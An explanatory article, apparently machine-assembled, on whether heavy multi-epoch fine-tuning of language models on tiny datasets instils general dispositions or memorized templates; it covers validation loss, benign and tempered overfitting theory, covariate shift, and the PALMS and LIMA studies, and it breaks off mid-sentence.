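# Does heavy multi-epoch tuning on tiny datasets instill dispositions or memorized templates?

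## What heavy tuning on a small dataset is, and how a disposition differs from a template

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train it on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the responses they want, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. LoRA, a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones.

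An epoch is one full pass over the training set, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one point in training. Developers differ widely in how many epochs they use. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, mention two epochs for Olmo 3, on more than two million examples, and 15 for LIMO, a curated set of reasoning problems. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, also trained for 15 epochs, on 1,000 examples. Heavy small-data tuning is at the high end of this range, with many epochs on a few dozen to a few thousand examples, often until the model can nearly recite them. People do it partly because good examples are expensive to produce, and the results often look good. The dispute is over whether the model has learned a general tendency or a stock of phrases.

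SFT works by lowering a number that measures how improbable the model finds the example responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, this cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\big[\ln p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \ln p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \ln p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given the prompt and the response so far. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Papers usually report the average loss per token, or the exponential of that average, called perplexity.

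Each update shifts the weights so that the example tokens become a little more probable. On fresh data, the loss keeps falling only if the model gets better at predicting such responses in general. When the same few hundred responses repeat, the model can also lower the loss by memorizing them. Kopiczko and colleagues tracked this with token accuracy, the share of response tokens that the model's top guess gets right. They held the total number of updates fixed, and their Olmo3-7B model reached about 76% on training text after one epoch on 51,200 examples, 92% after 8 epochs on 6,400, and 100% after 32 epochs on 1,600.

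*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) gives the loss curve for a smaller case, a LoRA run of 1,000 iterations on a few hundred mathematics problems. Training loss fell from 0.476 to 0.004. Validation loss, measured on held-out examples, fell to a low of 0.374 at iteration 200 and then climbed to 0.826, which raised perplexity from 1.45 to 2.28. The paper places the switch from general reasoning patterns to copying exact token sequences at iteration 200. The loss curve alone can't establish this, because a model could memorize its training set, still behave well on everything else, and produce much the same curve.

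### Disposition, template, elicitation

A tuned model that behaves as its trainers wanted may have acquired a disposition, a tendency that shows on inputs unlike the training examples in topic, wording and format. The term comes from psychology. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes dispositions as the underlying tendencies that shape how people respond in social situations. The model may instead have acquired a template, meaning wording, structure or format from the training examples that it replays when a new input resembles one of them. A third possibility is elicitation, in which the behaviour was already latent in the pretrained model and tuning only made it more likely.

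The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues is a well-known version of the elicitation view. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which formats to use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear mechanism for elicitation. If a learner has $m$ candidate rules for a task and an example fits only one of them, that example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty, or ten bits for 1,024 candidates. In the paper's illustration, the question "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model can already produce each of these answers, and one example may settle which kind is wanted.

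Measurements support the same view. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked how short a program could be and still adapt a pretrained model to a task. They found that 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. For comparison, 100 answers of 80 words each take up roughly 50 kilobytes of plain text. Critics of the hypothesis reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be surprising if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to loose definitions. Either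 way, the evidence concerns how little it can take to adapt a model, and it doesn't show that any particular behaviour in a heavily tuned model was elicited.

It would help to have a measure that tells eliciting from teaching, and Donoway and colleagues propose one, the excess description length:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum adds up the loss $\ell$ on each of the $n$ training examples just before the model first trains on it. The last term subtracts the loss that the final model, with weights $\theta^*$, would have on the same number of new examples. The difference estimates how much generalizable information the model absorbed. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In heavy tuning, training runs far past the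 usual stopping point and test loss rises, so the estimate can turn negative, as though the model had lost information, even where its answers have improved.

The disposition and template readings differ over where a behaviour shows up, whereas elicitation is about where it came from. A tuned model could be polite on every topic, in fresh words, without having learned anything new, because pretraining text already contains many examples of politeness. More than one reading can also apply to the same model. A single reply can combine a copied opening line with caution that no training example spelled out. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the shallow part of alignment training from the rest and found that it was large, especially for safety and toxicity, but not the whole.

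### Four tests

A behaviour is more likely to be a disposition than a memorized template if it persists when the prompt is reworded, appears in unrelated topics and formats, is expressed in words absent from the training set, and affects the model's choices as well as its phrasing.

Take an invented case. A developer tunes a model for 30 epochs on 100 answers to questions about houseplants. Every answer is polite and hedged. Most open by thanking the reader for the question, and many close by suggesting that a local nursery may know better. The readings make these predictions:

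| Test | Template | Disposition | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording: the same question as a curt command with typos | Politeness fades as the prompt drifts from the training questions | Politeness stays | Politeness stays |
| Unrelated topics and formats: a tax question, a code review | The manner vanishes, or a stock line turns up out of place (a nursery recommended for tax advice) | Polite, with hedges that suit the topic | Much the same, perhaps with other habits of courteous writing that no training answer had |
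| New words | The same openings and hedges | Hedges the training set never used | Hedges like those the untuned model writes when asked to be careful |
| Choices: a quiz with a "not sure" option | The same picks as before tuning | "Not sure" more often where the answer is doubtful | Depends on what was latent: a courteous style leaves the picks alone, a cautious character shifts them |

The template column differs clearly from the disposition and elicitation columns, which are nearly the same as each other. The four tests are therefore good at detecting a template, but they can't easily distinguish a newly learned disposition from one the model already had and tuning brought out. Prompting the untuned model to be polite and careful gives some further evidence. If the prompt alone produces the same behaviour just as broadly, tuning may not have taught the model anything new.

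The test on unrelated topics has to cover a wide range, because people can't reliably predict a small dataset's effects by reading its examples. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of ordinary-looking SFT sets of about 150 examples each, all of which changed a model's behaviour outside their own subject. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of these sets predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for surprising cases, so their results don't show how often everyday datasets have such effects.

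What a model writes about itself is a poor guide to the choices it makes. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted models to take on an agreeable persona. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the models' tendency to give way to a user's contrary opinion hardly changed. The study used prompting, not tuning, but the same risk applies to tuning. The houseplant model might well describe itself as cautious and still answer the quiz exactly as it did before.

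In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions was written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. They reasoned that if a model had only linked wordings together, its answers elsewhere should change in no particular direction. If it had only picked up a gloomy register, all the negative beliefs should rise together, and if it had acquired the belief, that belief should rise above the others. The models then chose among six replies to new situations, including kinds of question that training had not covered, such as how a person copes or explains events. On those kinds of question, the share of replies expressing the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points. None of the 576 questionnaire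 replies appeared in the training text, and only 1.7% shared a five-word run with it. The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions they were able to answer, models trained on the "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

That is hard to explain with a pure template, but wording still mattered. In the most closely examined model, the third of items whose replies most resembled the training text shifted by 39 points, while the third whose replies least resembled it shifted by 15, so something like a template seems to have contributed alongside the belief.

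### Why validation loss can rise while answers stay good

None of the four tests uses validation loss, the metric most developers watch. During heavy tuning on a small dataset, validation loss usually starts rising early, which textbooks call overfitting. A small calculation shows why this rise doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

A classifier chooses between two labels and is right on 70% of held-out items. If it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.70 every time, its average loss is

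$$-0.7 \ln 0.70 - 0.3 \ln 0.30 \approx 0.61$$

Now let it make exactly the same choices with a probability of 0.99:

$$-0.7 \ln 0.99 - 0.3 \ln 0.01 \approx 1.39$$

The loss has more than doubled, while accuracy hasn't changed. Loss falls by about a third of a point on each item the classifier gets right, but rises from 1.2 to 4.6 on each item it gets wrong. At that level of confidence, accuracy would have to rise to about 87% to bring the loss back to 0.61, so a model can become a good deal more accurate and still have a higher loss.

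Repeated passes push in this direction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training items correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. They observed this in an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard benchmark with 100 classes. Late in training, after epoch 250, test loss got worse while test error fell from 29% to 27%. *Switchcraft* (2026) shows a milder version in a small text classifier that routes requests between models. Validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5, but the F1 score, which depends only on the final decisions, kept rising slowly until between epochs 7 and 12.

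*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion distinct tokens, far more data than any small SFT set. After the model began to overfit, it assigned less and less probability to both the right and wrong options on multiple-choice questions, but the gap between them kept widening in favour of the right ones.

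Open-ended prompts add a problem that classifiers don't have, because a question about watering a fern has many good answers and the validation set holds only one. Suppose there are 50 equally good answers, each equally likely to be the reference. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 50 has a loss of about 3.9 for the whole answer. A model that puts 0.99 on one of them and splits the rest evenly among the other 49 has an expected loss of about 8.3, even though every answer it gives is good. The second model's answers are less varied, which may matter to some users, but its low probability for the reference answer doesn't mean its replies are bad.

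So a rising validation loss can be harmless, but it isn't necessarily. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on 5,000 examples for one to eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum at about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while an automated judge rated the eight-epoch models at least as good on the task itself. The judge used the same criterion that the training data was built to pass. On IFEval, a separate test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, scores fell with extra epochs in about half the cases, in one case from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight.

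## Theory: when fitting every example is harmless, and what happens when the inputs change

In the runs of O'Neill and colleagues, extra epochs left some scores unharmed but cut another by more than half. Statisticians have a general theory of when fitting the training data too closely does damage. It centres on interpolation, where a model fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Noise is any part of an output that the input doesn't determine, such as a labelling mistake or the choice of one good phrasing over another in a written answer. Most of the theory concerns models far simpler than a language model, but it describes exactly where the fitted noise ends up in the model and when it affects predictions.

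### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using true labels in one run and random labels in another. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images in both runs. Its accuracy on new images was 86% after training on true labels and 10% after training on random labels, the same as chance. Training on random labels took only a small factor longer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels.

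This undermines the usual reason for trusting a good fit. Classical theory limits the gap between training error and error on new data by limiting the flexibility of the set of possible models. A close fit is evidence of a real pattern if the models can't fit meaningless labels, but not if the network can fit any labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give a short argument in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* for why the classical bounds fail here. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier is wrong on a share $q$ of new cases. A classifier with zero training error then has a gap of at least $q$, however much data it trains on, so no valid bound on the gap can shrink below $q$.

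Part of the explanation is that these networks have far more parameters than they need. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, where the model had just enough features to fit the training set and had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier low. This pattern is called double descent, and the point where the error peaks is called the interpolation threshold.

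At the threshold, a model has almost no freedom in how it fits the data and often needs large weights that nearly cancel one another. Beyond it, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and training tends to find one with small weights. In a toy case with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues measured the scaled length of the weight vector at about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve was smoother. They describe this as a preference for the simplest function that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links an individual model's simplicity to its accuracy on new data, so calling a model simple doesn't explain why it predicts well.

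Belkin and colleagues varied the size of the model, whereas heavy tuning keeps the size fixed and adds passes over the data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that the test error of a large image classifier of fixed size could fall, rise and fall again as training went on, most clearly when some labels were wrong. Smaller networks didn't show the second fall, and all the networks started from random weights. A late recovery is therefore possible in heavy tuning, but these results don't show that it is likely.

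### Where a linear model puts the noise

The best-understood case is linear regression with more input features than examples. Each of $n$ examples has an input vector $x_i$ and an output $y_i = x_i^\top \theta^* + \varepsilon_i$, where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Infinitely many weight vectors fit such data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator:

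$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs as rows and $y$ contains the outputs. The formula is linear in $y$, so the fitted weights are the sum of a part from the true signal and a part from the noise, $X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon$. Whether fitting every example is harmless depends on how much error the noise part causes on a new input.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, showed that this depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed. List the directions of input space in order of variance, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and call the first $k$ strong and the rest weak. Two quantities, the effective ranks, measure roughly how many weak directions there are:

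$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i^2}$$

If there are $m$ weak directions with equal variance, both ranks equal $m$. If one weak direction dominates the others, both are close to 1. The rank $r_k$ fixes the boundary between strong and weak: $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant greater than 1. The rank $R_{k^*}$ then enters the error caused by noise:

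$$\text{excess error from noise} \approx \sigma^2 \left( \frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \right)$$

Excess error is the squared error beyond what the true weights would give. The theorem has upper and lower bounds of this form, which match up to constant factors. The fraction $k^*/n$ accounts for the usual error in estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples. The fraction $n/R_{k^*}$ accounts for the error from fitting the noise, and it is small when the weak directions greatly outnumber the examples. If $k^*$ is more than a certain fraction of $n$, the excess error is at least a constant share of $\sigma^2$. The upper bound also has a term for the signal, which is small when $r_0$, the total variance divided by the largest variance, is small compared with $n$.

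When all these terms are small, overfitting is benign, meaning that the model interpolates noisy data and still predicts almost as well as possible on new data from the same source. This requires inputs with a few strong directions and a very large number of weak ones whose variances add up to little. Choosing the smallest weights that fit the data isn't enough on its own. If the inputs have exactly as many directions as there are examples, all equally strong, the minimum-norm rule has a substantial excess error. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) considers interpolators that minimize other measures of size, such as the sum of the absolute weights. For these, overfitting can be benign with Gaussian inputs and harmful with others, or the reverse.

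### The same weights on different inputs

Suppose there are $n = 100$ examples with noise variance 1. The inputs have one strong direction of variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001. The true weight is 1 on the strong direction and 0 on all the others.

The effective ranks come first. With no direction counted as strong, $r_0 = 2/1 = 2$, which is far below 100. With one strong direction, $r_1 = 1/0.0001 = 10{,}000$, so $k^* = 1$ for any moderate $b$. The weak directions have equal variance, so $R_1$ is also 10,000. Ignoring constant factors, the noise adds

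$$1 \times \left( \frac{1}{100} + \frac{100}{10{,}000} \right) = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$$

The 0.01 from the weak directions can also be found step by step:

1. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The weak parts of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, because there are so many directions in which they can differ.
2. To absorb the noise $\varepsilon_i$ of one example, the model can therefore add $\varepsilon_i$ times that example's weak part to its weights. This hardly affects its fit to the other 99.
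3. The 100 additions have a combined squared length of about 100. Over 10,000 directions, this comes to a squared weight of 0.01 in each.
4. On a new input, each direction adds its squared weight times its variance, or 0.01 × 0.0001. The 10,000 directions together add 0.01.

The model has reproduced 100 noisy outputs exactly, and its error on new data is about 1.02, when no model could get below 1.

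Now suppose that new inputs vary 100 times as much in the weak directions, with a variance of 0.01 in each. The trained weights and the true relation between input and output stay the same. Step 4 now gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The excess error is about 1.01, slightly higher than that of a model that always predicts zero.

| New inputs | Strong direction adds | Weak directions add | Excess error |
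|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| No variation in the weak directions | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 times the variance in the weak directions | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| The same 100-fold increase, but training had 1,000,000 weak directions of variance 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first three rows describe the same trained model, so whether its overfitting is benign depends on the test distribution as well as the model. A validation set from the training source can't show how the model will do on inputs from other sources.

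Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, derived the general rule behind the table. If new inputs have $\alpha$ times the old variance in the strong directions and $\beta$ times in the weak ones, the noise term becomes roughly $\sigma^2(\alpha k/n + \beta n/R_k)$. Having more weak directions protects against a large $\beta$ but not against a large $\alpha$. They also fitted linear interpolators to photographs. Accuracy improved when they blurred the test images, which removes variance, and fell when they added pixel noise, which increases variance in the weak directions.

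They also trained three-layer networks to near-zero loss. These behaved like the linear model when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, but not when the inputs had fewer, however wide the network was. It isn't obvious which case heavy small-data tuning resembles. If a model's internal vectors have 4,096 dimensions, it has far more dimensions than a set of 100 answers has examples. But if each answer is 100 tokens long, the set contains 10,000 separate predictions, which is more than the number of dimensions.

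The 2024 formula assumes that the old and new inputs vary along the same set of directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* and found that, within the weak directions, only the overall amount of variation in the new inputs matters. They also built a case in which the usual remedy, a penalty on large weights, reduces the excess error no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, however strong the penalty. A method that keeps noise out of the weak directions, by first finding the strong directions and fitting weights only there, achieves $1/n$. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, that is an excess error of 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

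The houseplant model from the previous section is loosely similar. Its training prompts hardly vary in features such as legal vocabulary or computer code, so these features are like weak directions. Tax questions and code reviews vary a lot in them, so if tuning has stored accidental details of wording there, those details could appear in the model's replies to such prompts.

The parallel covers only accidental features of the training answers, though. If nearly every answer thanks the reader, a model has to learn to do the same to predict further answers from the same source. In this theory, a template that runs through the whole dataset is signal, and copying it is correct. The harm comes when the right answer changes along with the topic. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, separates covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, from posterior drift,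 in which the relation between inputs and outputs changes too, and argues that drift is at least as important to study. An off-topic template is closer to drift, because recommending a nursery helps someone asking about a fern but not someone asking about a tax return. Drift, which is absent from the worked example, would add a separate error that more data from the old source can't remove.

### Tempered overfitting, and why grokking is different

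Even without any shift, overfitting in real networks is rarely benign. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their test error behaves as the training set grows without limit. In benign overfitting, the error approaches the lowest possible level. In tempered overfitting, it settles at a higher but finite level. In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without bound or, for classifiers, reaches the level of random guessing.

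In kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on a very large set of derived features, the harm from fitting noise depends on how quickly the features' variances fall. If the variance of the $i$-th feature falls as $i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, and large weights aren't penalized, the test error approaches $a\sigma^2$ as the training set grows, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With $a = 2$, fitting the noise doubles the error, and more data doesn't remove the increase. Overfitting is catastrophic if the variances fall much faster, and benign only if they fall very slowly.

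Image classifiers trained until they fitted every label were tempered. Their error on correctly labelled test images was close to the share of wrong labels in training, so 20% wrong labels led to roughly 20% test error. A program that copied the label of the most similar training image would have about the same error. Stopping training early brought networks of the same design much closer to the benign case.

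Another of their experiments followed a single network through training, so it is the most relevant of these results to the question of epochs. The correct output was always 1, with random noise added to each training example. Test error quickly fell almost to the best possible level. Once training error dropped below the noise level, the network could improve its fit only by learning the noise, and test error rose until it levelled off.

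How much such overfitting harms a language model depends on the kind of noise it fits. Fitting the choice of one good phrasing over another can raise validation loss without making the answers worse, but fitting factual mistakes can make the answers wrong. A carefully checked dataset is therefore less risky to interpolate than one full of errors, although validation loss may rise just as much.

In grokking, by contrast, long training eventually helps. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97. In one run, the network learned the half of the table it trained on within about 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance long after that and became nearly perfect only after about a million updates. Such a network starts from random weights, can't do the task at first, and ends up with an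 exact rule for the whole table.

A pretrained language model can usually give reasonable answers before tuning starts, and there is no exact rule for good tone or style. The model's validation loss also tends to rise as tuning continues. In hyperfitting, described in a later section, the loss stays high while the generated text improves. Grokking is therefore not evidence that a model with rising validation loss will recover with longer training.

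### Rare cases that a model has to memorize

Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that fitting an odd example can be necessary, not just harmless. Feldman says a learner memorizes a label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. This is narrower than reciting a text token by token. The argument is about rare kinds of input, the "long tail" of a distribution. When a training set contains only one example of a rare kind, its label looks much like noise, but more inputs of that kind may appear later.

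Suppose 400 rare kinds of question each make up 0.05% of all questions, or 20% in total, and a training set has 1,000 examples. Each rare kind then appears 0.5 times on average, and about 121 of them (30%) appear exactly once. Those kinds account for 6% of future questions. A learner that treats every one-off example as noise will get that 6% wrong, apart from lucky guesses.

A learner can't easily memorize only the useful examples. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, reports that mislabelled examples and informative rare ones look the same during training, so a method that fits the rare ones will also fit the mislabelled ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that a high rate of wrong labels can make memorization harmful overall, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing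 Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues, however, that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

In a small tuning set, this argument supports learning unusual content, such as the fact, found in only one answer, that a cactus needs almost no water in winter. It doesn't support learning that answer's exact wording, since many other wordings convey the same fact. SFT makes both the content and the wording more likely, because the loss includes every token of the response.

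### From linear models to fine-tuned transformers

The link between linear theory and fine-tuning is an approximation. If tuning moves the weights only a little from their pretrained values $\theta_0$, the model's output changes almost linearly:

$$f(x, \theta) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0)$, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, replaces the input vector, and the change in the weights replaces the unknown coefficients. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this approximation to relate its linear analysis to real models.

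In a linear model, gradient descent from $\theta_0$ reaches the interpolator closest to $\theta_0$:

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X(\theta^* - \theta_0) + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} \varepsilon$$

Good pretraining makes $\theta^* - \theta_0$ small, so there is less to learn, but the noise term is the same as for a model that starts from zero. If the pretrained model already does most of what the trainers want, most of what heavy tuning adds may be noise.

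The overadaptation paper studies one remedy, combining the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Suppose, in the worked example, that the pretrained weights were free of noise and wrong by 0.2 on the strong direction. Averaging the two sets of weights halves the fitted noise, which cuts the error it causes on the shifted inputs from 1.01 to about 0.25. Averaging also undoes half of the useful correction, but this adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the error.

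Fine-tuning can also do damage without any noise in the data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a new final layer on top of frozen features. Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on data like the training set and 7% less accurate on shifted data. They explain this with a two-layer linear model. The final layer starts at random, and while it is still wrong, training also changes the features beneath it. Those features change only for the kinds of input in the training set, so other inputs keep their old features while the final layer is fitted to the new ones. Training the final layer first and everything else afterwards avoided most of the drop in accuracy.

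SFT usually keeps the pretrained model's final layer, so it avoids the random initialization that causes most of the damage in that account. A weaker version of the problem could still arise, because every layer adapts to a narrow set of prompts while its response to other prompts changes in ways that no training example constrains.

Other theory suggests how tuning might bring out abilities that a model already has. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks, where each feature's effective weight is a product of weights from different layers, in the simplest case $w = uv$. If training pushes $w$ with strength $g$, $w$ changes at the rate $g(u^2 + v^2)$. A feature that pretraining left at $u = v = 1$ therefore moves 100 times as fast as one at $u = v = 0.1$. A few updates can strengthen a familiar feature well before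 a new one develops, which fits the elicitation reading. The paper finds four regimes of fine-tuning, depending on how the weights were initialized before pretraining. The regime that both reuses and refines features works best when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features.

The number of distinct examples also matters. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyses a small transformer that learns facts in pretraining and is then fine-tuned to answer questions about some of them. The model can answer questions about the other facts if the fine-tuning examples cover enough templates, which here means patterns for stating a relation, such as the one between a person and a birthplace. If the examples cover too few, it may hallucinate. Suppose each example touches five of 1,000 templates at random. Then 100 examples cover about 39% of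 the templates. Training on the same 100 examples thirty times leaves coverage at 39%, while adding new examples would increase it. Learning templates in this sense is what lets the model generalize.

A growing body of theory covers transformers, but it does not yet closely match the conditions of heavy tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a wide enough transformer decoder, the type of network behind most language models, stays close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning. It focuses on early stopping, whereas heavy tuning deliberately continues for longer. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists earlier proofs of benign overfitting in transformers, but they cover image classifiers and models that learn a classification rule from examples in the prompt.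 Bartlett and colleagues had already cautioned that their theorem doesn't directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly, because it assumes a kind of independence among the inputs that such networks lack.

The theorems also concern the error of a single prediction on an input the model didn't influence. A language model adds each token it writes to its input before predicting the next, so even a prompt on a familiar topic can lead to text unlike any training answer. If each token had a 1% chance of leading to such text, 87% of 200-token replies would reach it, and fitted noise might then matter more. A heavily tuned model might also stay on familiar text because it gives each next token such high probability. The linear results don't settle which effect is larger, so experiments on generated text are needed.

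## Small instruction sets judged by people

PALMS (2021) and LIMA (2023) are the best-known attempts to change a language model's behaviour with a small dataset. Both relied on people to judge the tuned models' output. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones they tuned, so their scores are outdated. They still matter to the dispute over templates and dispositions because both reported broad changes in behaviour from 1,000 examples or fewer.

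### PALMS: 80 questions and answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, wanted OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer sensitive questions in line with a chosen set of values. They picked eight topics, including health, relationships and injustice, and wrote a position on each. They wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and the other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted topics on which the model had done badly. They fine-tuned models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters for two epochs. The largest model had only 40 updates, with four examples in each.

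Any well-written text might have improved the model, so the researchers also tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Each model answered 40 new questions on the eight topics, three times each. Three raters scored how well each answer matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The models tuned on the 80 pairs scored higher than both the untuned and the control models, and the largest models gained the most. The models tuned on the pairs also had the lowest automatic toxicity scores, followed by the control models and then the untuned ones.

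Solaiman and Dennison found that 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set. As an example of a similar pair, they give "What would make me more likable?" from training and "How do I make my classmates like me?" from the test. The model therefore can't simply have been looking up stored answers. But the training and test items were all questions, while the control passages were ordinary prose, so some of the advantage over the control models may come from practice at answering questions in a measured tone. A stricter control would have used eighty neutral questions answered by the same writer.

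One of Solaiman and Dennison's tests went beyond the question-and-answer format, and the effect of tuning carried over unevenly. The models completed sentences such as "She was very" 800 times each, and the researchers compared the most common descriptive words. When the prompt was about white people, the top word was "Supremacy" for the largest untuned model and "Canadians" for the tuned one. The tuned models' words were more neutral overall, although some new biases appeared and smaller tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism.

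They guess that the model draws on pretraining text that already shows the desired behaviour, which is the elicitation reading. They didn't test this, but it fits the larger effect in larger models, which generally learn more from pretraining. They also expect the method to work poorly for cultures that are rare in the pretraining data. Tuning a model towards such a culture's values would be one way to test the guess.

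### LIMA: 1,000 examples and 15 epochs

Zhou and colleagues used more data and many more passes. They tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs containing about 750,000 tokens. Of these pairs, 400 came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The team wrote the remaining 200. The prompts were varied but the responses had a uniform style, and many of the team's own answers began by acknowledging the question. Training ran for 15 epochs, though the team picked the final checkpoint by hand from those between the 5th and 10th epochs.

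Zhou and colleagues set out to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that tuning mainly teaches a pretrained model which formats to use. Pretraining text contains forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries and patient explanations, so under this hypothesis tuning would mostly select which of them the model imitates. From this they infer that a fairly small set of examples should be enough. But good results from 1,000 examples don't prove that the model already had the behaviour, because a small set could also be enough to teach a template.

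In the main evaluation, crowd workers saw a prompt with one answer from LIMA and one from another model. They chose the better answer or marked neither as significantly better. Over 300 prompts, LIMA did at least as well as GPT-4 in 43% of cases, but this figure counts every tie in LIMA's favour. A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, separates out the ties and estimates how the vote would have split without them:

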